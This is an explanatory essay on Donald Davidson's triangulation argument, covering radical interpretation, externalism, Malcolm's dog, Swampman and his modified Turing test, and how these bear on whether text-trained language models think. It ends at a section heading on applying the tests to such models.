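# Davidson's triangulation requirement and language models trained on human conversation

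## Davidson's project and how language models are trained

A dairy farmer and a chatbot can both produce the sentence "The cow is in the barn." The farmer learned the word "cow" as a child, in front of cows, from people who were looking at the same animals. A chatbot trained only on text has never encountered a cow. It learned the word from a vast number of sentences that people wrote about cows, and it can now explain how a cow digests grass about as well as the farmer can. Is its word "cow" about cows in the way the farmer's is, and does the chatbot think anything when it produces the word?

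The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) held that a creature can think only if it has communicated with another creature about a world to which both respond. He called this arrangement triangulation, and he argued that animals cannot think because they lack its linguistic part. He wrote a little about computers, but he died seventeen years before GPT-3, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, count as the first widely recognised large language model. Applying his view to such systems requires understanding what he wanted to explain and what people do when they build and use a model.

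### What Davidson wanted to explain

Lepore and Ludwig (2004) relate in *Donald Davidson* that Davidson wrote his Harvard dissertation on a dialogue of Plato and then, at Stanford in the 1950s, ran experiments on how people make decisions. Someone who takes a bet may want the prize badly or may think winning is likely, and the choice alone does not show which. Davidson found a way to work out the desire and the belief at once without assuming either, then learned that Frank Ramsey had already done so in 1926. A similar problem later became central to Davidson's philosophy of language.

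Davidson's larger question was how thought is possible. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) complains that philosophers since Descartes have treated two problems as one. One is the sceptic's problem of how anyone can justify the belief that there is a world outside the mind. The other comes first, though philosophers had mostly overlooked it, and is how anyone comes to have beliefs, true or false, and to appreciate that a belief may be false. Thought in Davidson's sense requires a grasp of the difference between how things seem and how they are, so he did not count the ability to tell things apart as thought, however useful that ability is to an animal.

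Davidson used "thought" to mean the states that philosophers call propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. A sentence can give the content of each state, which is what the state is about and how it represents that thing. A farmer may believe that the cow is in the barn, hope that it is, or wonder whether it is. These are different attitudes with the same content. For Davidson, to grasp a content is to know what would have to be so for it to be true, even if one doesn't care whether it is. He said he understood perfectly well what it would take for it to have rained in Perth, Australia, on 1 May 1912, but had no opinion about whether it had and no interest in finding out.

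Davidson also holds that a thought has its content only alongside many related beliefs, a doctrine called holism. To wonder whether they are seeing a black snake, someone must believe many other things, such as that a snake is an animal, that it has no feet, and that it is smaller than a mountain. There is no fixed list of required beliefs, but someone who held none of these would not be wondering about a snake. A chatbot can produce any sentence that might go on such a list, which is partly why the dispute about language models is about other things, chiefly what connects the sentences to snakes.

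### The field linguist

Davidson examined the connection between words and things through a thought experiment he called radical interpretation. Suppose someone has to understand a stranger's language from scratch, without a dictionary, a translator, or detailed knowledge of what the stranger believes. What evidence could she use?

The standard example comes from Davidson's teacher, W. V. O. Quine, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* works it through in Davidson's version. A rabbit runs past a linguist and a speaker of an unknown language, and the speaker says "Gavagai!" The linguist notes that the speaker held this sentence true on Saturday at noon, with a rabbit in view. After enough occasions of the same kind she generalises: speakers of this language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She then takes the generalisation as support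 for a claim about truth:

"Gavagai!", spoken by x at time t, is true if and only if a rabbit is visible to x at t.

The form of that last statement comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to derive one like it for every sentence of a formal language from a finite set of rules about the parts of sentences. Davidson proposed that a theory of this kind, if it gave the right conditions for all of a speaker's sentences, would enable anyone who knew it to understand the speaker. Verheggen (2017) points out in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* that, after the first rabbit, "Gavagai" could still mean that something furry is going by, or something cute. The linguist has to hear it in many more situations, and alongside many other expressions, before she can conclude that it is about rabbits.

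The generalisation does not by itself establish the claim about truth, because what people hold true depends on both what their sentences mean and what they believe, and the linguist knows neither. If she knew one, she could work out the other, as with the bettor's hopes and expectations. Davidson addresses this with the principle of charity, which has two parts. Under correspondence, the linguist assumes that speakers are mostly right about what is in plain view, so their beliefs about their surroundings are about the things that prompt those beliefs. Under coherence, she assumes that their beliefs and actions are mostly consistent with one another.

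The two assumptions can conflict. Lepore and Ludwig imagine a man who aims an elephant gun at his refrigerator before opening the door. An interpreter makes better sense of him by assuming he has a false belief about what is inside. So charity lets an interpreter disagree with a speaker about some things, and different compromises between the two assumptions may fit the evidence equally well. Davidson accepted that a speaker's words can therefore have more than one correct interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* reports that he compared this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same facts.

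Davidson thought the linguist's procedure showed what makes words mean what they do, and Verheggen stresses that this was his main aim, more than explaining how anyone finds out what words mean. Moving from the procedure to the nature of meaning requires an assumption Davidson never gave up, that meaning is public, in the sense that a well-placed observer could learn whatever a speaker's words mean. Someone who rejects this assumption can accept all of Davidson's account of the linguist as an account of evidence, but deny that it shows what meaning is.

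### Externalism, and near and far causes

Davidson is an externalist because, on his account, the linguist treats rabbits as determining what "Gavagai" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* defines externalism as the view that having certain mental states, such as beliefs, requires standing in the right relation to one's environment. Internalists hold that having them depends only on what the thinker is like internally.

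In *Externalisms*, Davidson defines perceptual externalism as the view that some thoughts could not have the contents they have unless they were tied to whatever in the world makes them true. The farmer's word "cow" is about cows because cows have typically prompted it, though he may also say "cow" of a horse at dusk, or in an empty kitchen. Verheggen adds that no externalist requires a speaker to have encountered what every one of her basic words refers to. A city child who has never been near a cow can still talk about cows. The fact that the chatbot has never seen a cow therefore does not settle whether its word "cow" is about cows. The harder question is whether a speaker could lack such contact for all of its words at once.

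Social externalism holds that the contents of a person's thoughts depend in some way on interaction with other thinkers. In many versions, the usage of a community sets the standard. Davidson discusses one that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, on which a child has mastered "table" when the child says "That's a table" where adults would say it, and the adults confirm it. Davidson thought this was incomplete, because a child could match the adults by sheer habit, and mastering a word also requires understanding that one may have applied it wrongly. In his own version, the other person matters more as a second observer of the same table than as a representative of local usage. On Verheggen's reading, Davidson differs from other externalists in claiming that perceptual externalism works only with the help of social externalism.

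His reason is that a word has many causes. When the farmer sees a cow, light from the animal strikes the farmer's retinas, nerves fire, and the farmer says "cow". Philosophers call the cow the distal cause of the word, because it is at a distance, and the light on the eye or the firing of the nerves a proximal cause. If the cause of a word fixes what the word is about, something has to single out the cow from the other causes. Tyler Burge, another externalist, had appealed to the "normal" cause, and Davidson replied that this could be "anything from the stimulation of nerve endings to the original big bang."

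Quine long tied meaning to patterns of stimulation at the nerve endings, the near end of the chain, whereas Davidson chose the far end from the start. He observed that translators have no idea what is going on at another person's nerve endings and go by what they can see and suppose the speaker can see too. According to Greimann (2005), Davidson also argued that if sensory impressions fixed meaning, a linguist could interpret a speaker correctly and still find the speaker massively wrong about the world. Davidson thought that a theory of meaning should not allow that kind of scepticism. He still had to explain what makes the cow the right cause, so he brought in a second observer, who sees the same cow but does not share the light on the first observer's eye.

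### How a language model comes to produce the word "cow"

A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple computing units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(token *i* | token 1, token 2, …, token *i* − 1)

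In pretraining, the first stage, engineers run a collection of text through the network and adjust its weights to improve these predictions. Suppose the collection contains the line "The farmer milked the cow." The model gets the first four words and assigns some probability to "cow". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 1 gives an error of zero, one half gives about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. An algorithm then changes the weights slightly so that the error on this line would be smaller next time. According to Millière and Buckner, the collection often contains trillions of words from websites, books, articles and other sources, along with computer code.

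Each token starts as a generic list of numbers, which the network's successive layers revise based on the other tokens. They do this through attention, which computes how much each token should draw on each of the others, so "cow" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about milking than in one about a bully who tries to cow his neighbours. Training judges the network only by how well it predicts the token the writer actually put next, so no cow needs to be present.

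Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into something people can talk with. Engineers first train it on chosen examples of requests with good responses. People then rank alternative responses, and more training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. The usual aims include helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Companies commonly use the rankings to train a second network to predict human preferences, because it can score far more responses than people could. For mathematics and programming, they also use automatic checks, such as running the code to see whether it works, in which case no person judges the individual answers.

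Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from the first stage of training that the finished system only predicts tokens. This conclusion leaves out post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Recognizing the fallacy is a reason not to dismiss language models quickly, but it does not show that they have the abilities in question. Millière and Buckner hold that answering many questions about a model's abilities requires studying the trained system itself.

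When someone talks with the finished model, the weights ordinarily stay fixed, but the context changes. The context is the sequence of tokens from which the model computes the next one. It contains the user's messages, the model's replies, and often instructions from the company. If the model describes an animal as a cow and the user objects that it is a bison, the objection becomes part of the context and affects what the model produces for the rest of the conversation. It has no effect in a new conversation unless the system has saved a note of it and adds the note to the new context, as some products do.

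The leading chatbots are now multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text, and some also accept sound or video. Typically, another part of the system converts an image into lists of numbers, which the network processes together with those for the words. Many systems can also use tools. A web search mostly returns more text written by people, but running a program or reading a thermometer returns something nobody wrote. Engineers have also connected models of this family to robots, which move in response to camera images and instructions.

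The distinction between near and far causes also applies to language models. The proximal cause of a model's output is the input that reaches the network, which for a text model is tokens. More distant causes usually include a writer and may include a cow that prompted the writer's words. When the input is a photograph, the causal chain runs from the cow through a camera to the network and doesn't require a writer to describe the cow, though people's captions probably helped the model learn to connect pictures with words.

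### Authors, raters and conversation partners

People play different roles in this process, and these roles are easy to confuse when we speak loosely of a model's "contact with humans".

The people who wrote the training text are by far the largest group involved in training a language model. Suppose a farmer described a sick cow on an internet forum in 2009. She was responding to the cow and to other farmers who answered her. Her sentences later helped to set a model's weights, but she never responded to the model, which did not exist yet. People who write sample responses for post-training also belong to this group, but they write with a model in mind.

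A rater does respond to the model. For example, a rater might compare two answers to a question about why a cow has stopped eating and pick the better one, and that choice helps to change the model's weights. But the rater generally sees only the answers, not the cow, and may prefer one for its tone. The rater's choice helps to adjust the model towards one kind of answer, but it isn't a reply to what the model said.

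A conversation partner replies in words. The farmer who asks a chatbot about her own cow can send a photograph, reject the first suggestion and report what happened when she tried the second. Each message affects the next response but leaves the weights unchanged. The company may later train a model on the saved conversation, which would make the farmer an author as well. If she clicked a button to mark an answer as good, she may also have become a rater. Anything she contributes to training takes effect only when the company next changes the weights.

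## What triangulation requires and why Davidson says animals fall short

Davidson's account requires a second creature, and whether an author, a rater or a conversation partner can be that creature depends on what he wanted it to do. He worked this out mostly by thinking about animals and small children. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) recalls giving at least ten talks called "Why Animals Can't Think". He admits that the title was tendentious, because the talks argued only that a creature needs a language to think. He also believed that only human beings have a language, but that was a separate opinion. If dolphins turned out to have one, his argument would give no reason to deny that they think. He meant the question of what can think to cover "anything else, if one wants", though he left aside whether computers' origin is the only thing that keeps them from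 being rational.

Davidson had two arguments for requiring a second creature. The first is about how anything could get the idea that it might be wrong. The second is about content, and starts from the fact that any response has many causes. He often did not separate them, but they need different premises, so someone could accept one and reject the other.

### The dog at the oak tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak, but doesn't see the cat swerve at the last moment and go up a maple. The dog paws at the oak's trunk and barks into its branches. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak tree, and Malcolm held that they would almost surely be right.

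Davidson replied by asking exactly what the dog is supposed to believe. The oak is the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Does it believe that the cat went up the same tree as last time? For a person these are separate beliefs, since a visitor who thought the maple was older could believe that the cat was in the oak and deny that it was in the oldest tree. Replacing one description with another of the same thing can turn a true report of someone's belief into a false one, a feature philosophers call semantic opacity. Davidson treated it as a mark of propositional attitudes, and he found it hard to make sense of applying this test to a dog.

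A defender of Malcolm could say that the dog believes of that oak that the cat went up it, however the dog thinks of the oak. Davidson answered that the dog must still pick out the oak in some way. If it thinks of the oak as a tree, it needs general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and burn, and nobody has any idea how to tell whether a dog believes that trees burn.

This shows that we can't say precisely what the dog believes, but it doesn't show that the dog believes nothing. Davidson recognized this, and wrote that such considerations suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language." He also granted that we explain and sometimes predict what dogs and frogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, that this works much as it does with people, and that we have no practical alternative.

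Davidson answered with the example of a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew nothing about missiles might have no better way to explain its path than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed that it could do so by turning left. She would have good grounds for this explanation, but she would be wrong, because the desire and the belief belonged to the people who built the missile. Davidson pointed out that a dog's behaviour is far more like ours than a missile's is, and that we often have no better explanation of it than one based on beliefs. The example therefore proves little about dogs directly, but it does show that we can successfully explain a thing's behaviour by attributing attitudes it lacks. To go further, Davidson had to name something that thought requires and that only language supplies.

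### From belief to language

The argument he gave in *Rational Animals*, the 1982 essay that introduced triangulation, has four premises when we spell it out:

1. A creature has propositional attitudes of any kind only if it has beliefs.
2. It has beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief.
3. It has the concept of a belief only if it grasps that a belief can be false, which is the concept of error.
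4. It has the concept of error only if it communicates with others in language.

If all four are true, a dog without language neither believes nor hopes that the cat is in the oak.

The first premise comes from holism. To hope that the cat went up the oak, someone must already believe a good deal about cats and oaks. The second premise, that a creature with no concept of a thought has no thoughts, is much more surprising, and Malcolm had denied it. He distinguished thinking that something is so from *having the thought* that it is so, and he allowed the dog only the first, simpler state. To have the thought, a creature must be aware that it is aware of something, and Malcolm agreed that this requires language. Davidson held that even the simpler state requires the concept of a thought. On his view, a farmer can still believe that the cow is in the barn without giving her belief any attention,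 so long as she has the concept and could apply it.

Davidson supported the second premise by appealing to the experience of surprise. Suppose a woman believes she has a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. Davidson thought that being surprised, and not merely startled, takes more than losing the belief. She has to notice a contrast between what she believed and what she believes now, which means believing that her earlier belief was false, and that is a belief about a belief. He then claimed that nobody could have the stock of beliefs that any belief requires without being able to be surprised in this way.

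The philosopher Donald Weiss had offered a case that tests the claim. Arthur, a sort of superdog from another planet, hatches alone on Earth. He has no language and never meets another creature, but people observe him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and hammers it, but it won't bend. He tries again, more slowly, then walks about in agitation and finally sits still for fifteen minutes, staring ahead. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal again and hammers it successfully. Weiss concluded that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs.

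Davidson agreed with Weiss that surprise was the right thing to look for. If Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts, and so he has beliefs. But Arthur has never communicated with anyone, so if he is surprised, the fourth premise is false. Davidson noted that Weiss's vocabulary begged the question, and he had to hold that the pacing and staring do not establish surprise. He may be right, but a reader who finds the description convincing has a reason to doubt the fourth premise before hearing any argument for it.

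The third premise is close to a definition, since anyone who understands what beliefs are understands that they can be false.

The remaining candidate is language. Davidson thought it clear that a creature that communicates in language has the concept of error. If two farmers disagree about whether the cow is in the barn, they have the same cow and barn in mind, and each thinks there is a fact that the other has got wrong. Davidson also thought that only communication could give a creature this concept, but he admitted that he did not know how to show this. He said only that he had no idea how else one could arrive at the concept. He put "argument" in quotation marks when describing his own reasoning, and he offered an analogy in place of the missing step.

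The analogy comes from surveying. A surveyor measures a baseline of length *b*, then stands at each end and takes the angle between the baseline and a distant tree. If the angles are α and β, the tree's distance from the baseline is

*b* × sin α × sin β ÷ sin(α + β)

If the baseline is 100 metres and the angle at each end is 80 degrees, the tree is about 284 metres away. Davidson imagined a man bolted to the earth. Without a baseline, the man can tell what direction the tree is in but not how far away it is. He might still deal successfully with many of the things around him.

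Davidson wrote that such a man could give no content to the question of where things are. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, stresses that the man can't even form a definite question about distance, let alone answer it, because nothing in his life gives him a use for the idea. Davidson meant the lone creature to be in the same position with respect to error. In its case, the ends of the baseline would be two speakers, and language would be the line between them. Each speaker has a view of the same object, and the possibility that their views differ gives both a use for the distinction between how something seems and how it is.

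Ludwig also points out that the argument relies on the principle that a creature has a concept only if its experience and behaviour leave some scope for applying it. Even if we grant this principle, Davidson still has to show that only another speaker can supply the second point of view. Ludwig doubts this, because one person can look again from closer up, and the surveyor in the analogy walks to the other end of the baseline alone.

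### Which of the causes

The argument from content addresses a problem that Davidson was slow to see as social. He had said for years that the simplest sentences are about their common cause. In *Externalisms* he admits that he originally meant the cause common to one speaker's various utterances, and that Quine, in conversation, rightly asked him which cause that was. Whenever a farmer says "cow" in front of a cow, the causes nearer to the farmer recur too, so the cow is not the only common cause.

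In *The Second Person* (1992), Davidson worked through the problem with a simpler example. A dog that gets food when it hears a bell soon salivates at the sound. Why do we say that it is responding to the bell? It would salivate just as much if someone made the air beside its ears vibrate in the same way or stimulated the right nerves. These nearer causes even seem to be better candidates, because they produce the response every time, whereas the bell does so only if nothing gets in the way. The same problem arises for a child who has learned to say "table" when a table is in view.

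We say the dog responds to the bell because we hear bells too and find their rings alike, while we know nothing about the dog's nerves. Davidson counted three patterns of similarity in the case of the child: the child finds tables alike, we find tables alike, and we find the child's utterances of "table" alike. If we draw a line from the child towards what prompts the word, and another from ourselves towards what we see when the child says it, the lines meet at the table, not at the child's retina, which we are not looking at. Two observers also share more remote causes, such as the sun that lights the table, and in *What Thought Requires* Davidson rules these out by choosing the *nearest* cause they have in common.

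A cause can also be unclear in width, meaning how much of the total cause is relevant. When the child says "table", the total cause includes the table, its colour, the daylight and the child's being awake. In *The Emergence of Thought*, Davidson says that the relevant part is the one that typically causes relevantly similar responses, and that the responses are similar because other people find them so. The second person therefore settles both how far away the cause is and how much of it is relevant.

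Davidson held that without a second creature there is no fact, not even an unknowable one, about what the child is responding to. He illustrated this with the solipsist, who believes that only his own mind exists. The solipsist's world could be any size, because nothing determines whether the causes of his experiences are on his skin or a mile away.

So far, though, we have done all the triangulating, and the dog needn't know anything about it. Davidson needed two further steps to reach language, and with them the argument runs as follows:

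1. In the most basic cases, a thought is about what typically causes it.
2. A creature's responses have many causes, near and far, and nothing about the creature by itself singles out one of them.
3. A second creature that responds to the same thing, and to the first creature, singles out the nearest cause they share.
4. To have a thought about that thing, a creature must have the concept of it, and so must recognise that another creature is responding to the same thing.
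5. It can know this only if the two are in communication.

The first three premises require other creatures to be present but don't require communication with them. Someone could accept these premises and conclude that animals living in groups respond to definite things in the world, and Davidson would agree. The fourth and fifth premises, which he set out in two paragraphs and called "hasty remarks", contain everything that separates a thinker from such an animal. The fourth resembles the claim about belief in *Rational Animals* that a creature must understand something about its own situation before it can have a thought at all. Davidson later maintained this position. In a passage that Ludwig quotes from *Epistemology Externalized*, Davidson says that two creatures interacting with each other and their surroundings provide "at best a necessary condition" for the concept of objectivity,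 and that only communication can provide the concept itself.

Communication in this sense does not require a common language. Davidson thought that if the last two people on Earth spoke Sherpa and English, they could understand each other perfectly well without either adopting the other's words. His mother kept a record of how he talked at the age of three, and he reports that nobody else in the family spoke that language, though he and his mother understood each other. Each speaker must intend the other to interpret the words in a certain way, and the other must be able to do so. A speaker who fails to get across what she intended has failed by her own standard, whether or not she has used the words as her neighbours do.

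Davidson recommended a later essay, *Three Varieties of Knowledge*, to readers who wanted an overview. People know their own minds, other minds and the world around them, and the essay argues from triangulation that nobody could have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the other two. Descartes had started from his own mind and tried to reach the rest by reasoning. On Davidson's view, anyone who can ask whether other people and a shared world exist already knows that they do.

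### From a lone animal to the honeyguide

*Externalisms* covers the same ground by adding one element at a time, beginning with a single animal that gets nothing relevant from other animals. Such an animal could come equipped for endless contingencies and could learn to deal with more. In another essay, Davidson imagines designing a robot for survival, with sensors, defences, several sources of energy and the capacity to learn. If the robot did something that defeated its designers' purpose, they would call that a mistake, but nothing in the design gives the robot the idea of a mistake. He says the same of an earthworm that eats poison. The worm only does what the stimulus causes it to do. It has not taken the poison for food, since it never classified anything as food. If an octopus has learned to choose the letter V and then chooses a W, it has gone wrong by its trainers' idea of similarity,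 but its choices fit some other rule just as well.

More animals don't help if they merely do the same thing. Davidson gives the example of a field of sunflowers, which all turn to face the sun. They are not following a rule, and planting more would not change that. Fish that keep formation in a shoal do respond to one another, but in *Externalisms* he says that this adds nothing important either. A few years earlier, in *The Emergence of Thought*, he had called a school of fish the simplest form of triangulation. His later view seems better, given what he wanted the triangle to do, because a fish that turns because its neighbour turned need not connect the neighbour's movement with anything else in the water.

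That connection makes the difference. Suppose that one creature utters "cow" in front of cows and another utters "vache", and that each comes to associate the other's sound with cows. Each can then detect a cow either by seeing it or by hearing the other creature. Each can also notice when what it sees doesn't match what it hears, perhaps because the other has a worse view.

Davidson's fullest example is a hunt. He watches a lioness stalk a gazelle. When the gazelle swerves to escape, she changes course to cut it off, so he says that she is after the gazelle. But he picked out the gazelle because it caught *his* attention. If a second lioness joins in, he no longer has to rely on his own choice of object, because he can compare the two lionesses and see that their responses, at the same times and places, converge on the gazelle. If one of them veers off, he can say that she has made an error,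 but only he is making the comparison. When the lionesses begin to work together to corner the gazelle, each watches the other as well as the prey and notes how the other reacts when it turns. The difference between acting in unison and failing to is then available to the lionesses themselves.

Davidson calls this arrangement a necessary condition for thought and language, and he also finds it in other animals. Some monkeys make different sounds for eagles, snakes and lions. Group members that haven't seen the predator respond to the call by climbing, running or hiding, depending on the danger. The honeyguide, an African bird, craves honey but cannot break into a hive. When it finds one, it flies above human honey hunters, and the direction and length of its flights indicate where the hive is. If the hunters stray, it corrects them. They break open the hive and share what is inside with the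 bird.

Davidson holds that the monkeys and the honeyguide have the basic triangle, though summaries of his work often suggest that animals lack it. They respond to distant things, they do so in company, and the responses of one creature are tied to the things that prompted them. He valued the basic triangle partly because it can exist without thought, and so could have come before it in evolution and in the life of each child. He still denied that the honeyguide believes or intends anything. The bird follows a set pattern, he wrote, and there is no reason to suppose that it has the idea of a false belief or of failing to carry out an intention. Its partners in the hunt are people, who have thoughts and language, but on his view their company does not give the bird either.

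The triangle makes error possible but does not by itself establish that anyone has made one. Suppose somebody puts a fake cow among the real ones, and everyone in the crowd but one individual stops muttering "cow". We could say that he has made a mistake, or equally that he has a different disposition, one that covers both cows and fakes. In Davidson's version in *What Thought Requires*, two individuals regularly see lions together and hide behind trees, each in sight of the other. One day the light is poor, and one of them reacts to a lion as he normally would to a gazelle. Each has learned to link the other's hiding with lions, so each is liable to hide when the other does. In *The Emergence of Thought*, Davidson describes this as coming to expect a lion. When their reactions don't match, the expectation fails, and he says this introduces the possibility of error.

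"Expect" and "notice" are words for what thinkers do, but Davidson uses them for creatures that, by his own account, don't think. He admitted the problem, writing that we have one vocabulary for mindless things and another for thinkers, but none for what lies between. "Expect" here has to mean something like readiness to react. In that sense many animals have expectations that fail, but this doesn't explain what more it takes to understand that an expectation was wrong.

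### What language and the grasp of error add

The monkeys and the honeyguide communicate in the everyday sense, but Davidson uses "linguistic communication" to mean the exchange of propositional contents, in which one creature tells another something that may be true or false and the other understands it. Producing the right sounds is not enough. Davidson remarked that if a mouse had the right vocal cords, someone could train it to say "cheese", but the word would have no meaning when the mouse said it, and the mouse would mean nothing by it. Infants start out producing words in much the same way, and would never acquire a language if they didn't.

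Davidson offered a way to measure how much a system of signals can express. We could write an English sentence beside each of the monkeys' three calls and have a complete manual. A language with ten names, ten simple predicates and nothing else has a hundred sentences, but an interpreter could still pair each whole sentence with one of her own, without connecting any name or predicate to an object. Adding "and" and "not" makes the number of sentences infinite, but simple rules about truth and falsity cover the new ones. "Some" and "all" require more. To understand "Some cow is in the barn" as part of a system of such sentences, an interpreter has to consider which things "cow" and "in the barn" are each true of. Davidson thought we have positive evidence that a speaker is attributing properties to objects only at this point, though he warned against being dogmatic about where exactly language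 or thought begins. Language models handle sentences of this kind easily, so the doubt about them concerns something other than expressive power.

It is harder to tell whether someone grasps the idea of error. Suppose a learner points at a bull and says "That's a cow." She may be misapplying the word, or she may be correctly using a word that for her also covers bulls. Davidson suggests checking whether she can also use "That's an udder", and whether she says it of cows but not usually of bulls. He calls learning to explain errors the large and necessary step. Someone who can say that a thing only looks green, or that the oasis she thought she saw was a mirage, has mastered the distinction between believing truly and believing falsely. Another sign, mentioned in *Externalisms*, is that a person who understands the difference between being right and following the crowd is willing to change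 her mind when the change fits better with further observations, even if nobody has disagreed with her. Davidson assumed that no animal does any of this, and psychologists have since tested that view on apes.

His conditions, in the order in which he builds them up, are these:

1. The creature responds to distal things, such as gazelles or cows.
2. A second creature responds to the same things.
3. Each creature links the other's responses to those things.
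4. The two communicate in language, so that each can understand what the other says about the things they share.
5. The creature grasps that what it believes or says may be false.

Davidson says all of these conditions are necessary for thought. The first three make up the basic triangle, and creatures without thought can meet them. He also requires a thinker to have a history of dealings with the world that traces back to ordinary things.

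Davidson regarded language as sufficient for thought, and the grasp of error as sufficient too, but he saw little progress in saying so. A creature that tells another something already has thoughts to express, so this explains thought by something that needs explaining just as much. He declined to give sufficient conditions that do not already mention minds. He believed that such conditions would reduce thought to something else, and he did not expect anyone to achieve that. He did think that the difference between grasping a concept and following a routine shows up in behaviour, but he offered no list of behaviours that would establish whether a lioness or a child grasps a concept, and so none that we could apply to a chatbot.

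## The case that a text-trained model fails the requirement

Davidson considered how someone could find out whether a computer thinks in two 1990 essays, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation", both in *Problems of Rationality*. He never said which behaviours would show that a chatbot thinks. The computers he had in mind played chess and looked up flight times. His doubts about them had little to do with how well they performed, so the same doubts apply to much better machines, including a model trained only on text.

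### A test that shows too little

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is the woman. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator after five minutes, and Davidson thought this prediction was probably right.

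Davidson found the contest distracting because tricks can fool even a shrewd interrogator for a while, and a thing might think even if nobody could mistake it for a person. His Modified Test removes the woman, so the interrogator exchanges messages with a single hidden object and has to decide whether it is thinking.

Suppose the object replies in good English, and its answers fit the questions and seem to show knowledge of the world. Davidson said this would be too much to attribute to accident. The answers must come from knowledge of English and of the world, and our evidence for this would be no better if the object were an English-speaking person. The interrogator therefore has good reason to suppose that thought is responsible for the replies, but he still doesn't know whether the object did the thinking.

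A hidden person might be typing the answers, but the interrogator can rule this out if he learns from a truthful source that the object works on its own. Davidson was more concerned about a programmer who understood English and knew what its words stood for, but gave the machine only connections between words. The interrogator would be right to take the answers as meaningful, because the programmer had given them a meaning, but the machine would mean nothing by them.

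Normally we have two ways of learning what people mean. We can see that they are people and infer that they learned their language as people do, in the presence of the things they talk about, or we can watch how their words relate to what is happening around them. Turing's test prevents both. Davidson thought the interrogator needed to see more outward evidence. He did not object, as Turing's critics often do, to judging by outward behaviour alone.

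Davidson therefore changed the test again and brought the object into the open, where the interrogator can see whether its answers change when a dog comes into the room. The object's body now matters, because it must be able to respond to many of the things the interrogator notices, and the interrogator must be able to tell that it does. Davidson called this a three-way interaction among object, interrogator and shared world, which is triangulation with a machine as one of the participants. He did not insist on human senses, and pointed out that blind people perceive the same things as sighted people. But he thought that large differences in what two creatures can perceive, or in how they move and show emotion, would limit communication between them and so limit thought. He was unsure how much like a person a thinker must be, and said it made most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter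 of degree, as it is in a growing child.

### Cogs, Swampman and the need for a past

Suppose the object also does well in the open. It says "That's a dog" when a dog is nearby, and as far as the interrogator can tell, it uses all its words as he does. If it were a person, he could assume that it had learned "dog" from encounters with dogs. But if it is a computer, engineers may have given it a sensor and a program that make it produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. Knowledge of dogs surely played some part in the machine's history, but it may have been only the engineers'.

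Davidson adapted an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show why this matters. In it, a man has never seen or heard of a dog but has lived among cogs, which are different animals that look exactly like dogs. When he meets a dog, he says "That's a dog." He would say this in all the situations in which we would, but his word applies to cogs, so he is mistaken. What he means depends on which animals he learned the word from, which his present behaviour doesn't reveal.

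Davidson concluded that a computer that has never experienced a dog can't mean *dog* by "dog", and added that there is no reason to think it means anything at all. This second claim goes well beyond his example, in which the man doesn't mean *dog* either but does mean something, because he has known cogs. To support it, Davidson has to suppose that the computer has had no dealings with anything that could give its word a meaning, as cogs do for the man's.

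In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson asks what we could take away from a person and still have a thinker. Origin isn't essential, since someone who hatched from an egg or was built by engineers might think as well as anyone. Neither is material, and he remarks that he would not change his mind about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips. Size and shape matter only if they interfere with communication. But Davidson holds that we cannot take away history. In his view, nothing can have a thought about "stars or squid or sawdust" unless the thought "somehow traces back causally to appropriate samples." A thinker must be able to learn, and must already have learned a great deal from dealings with the world.

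Davidson gave the most famous illustration of this in a 1987 thought experiment. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which he called Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, returns their greetings in what sounds like English, moves into his house and appears to write articles on radical interpretation. Nobody can tell the difference. But Swampman can't recognise the friends, since it never knew them. It can't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because it didn't learn the sound in a setting that would give the sound that meaning, or any meaning. Davidson said he did not see how Swampman could be said to have any thoughts.

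Davidson returned to Swampman in "Representation and Interpretation" and said that the copy would have no thoughts because it lacks a past, not because lightning made it. Presumably it could acquire a past by living in Davidson's house and talking to his friends, though Davidson doesn't say how long that would take. He admitted that it was unclear what kind of history each kind of thinking needs, and relied on cases that seemed clear to him. For example, someone born long after the American Civil War can't remember it, however much they have heard about it, and you don't know a person you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with. Lepore and Ludwig see a conflict between Swampman and Davidson's field linguist. The linguist seems to need only a speaker's present dispositions, and Swampman shares all of Davidson's.

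Davidson was not arguing that machines can't think. He wrote that a person is a physical object that works according to physical laws, so there is no reason why people could not design and build an object just like one. Turing had suggested giving a computer sense organs and letting it learn as a child does. Turing considered this an efficient way to produce an adult mind, and Davidson criticized him for not seeing it as the only way.

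### Giving the tests to a text-trained model

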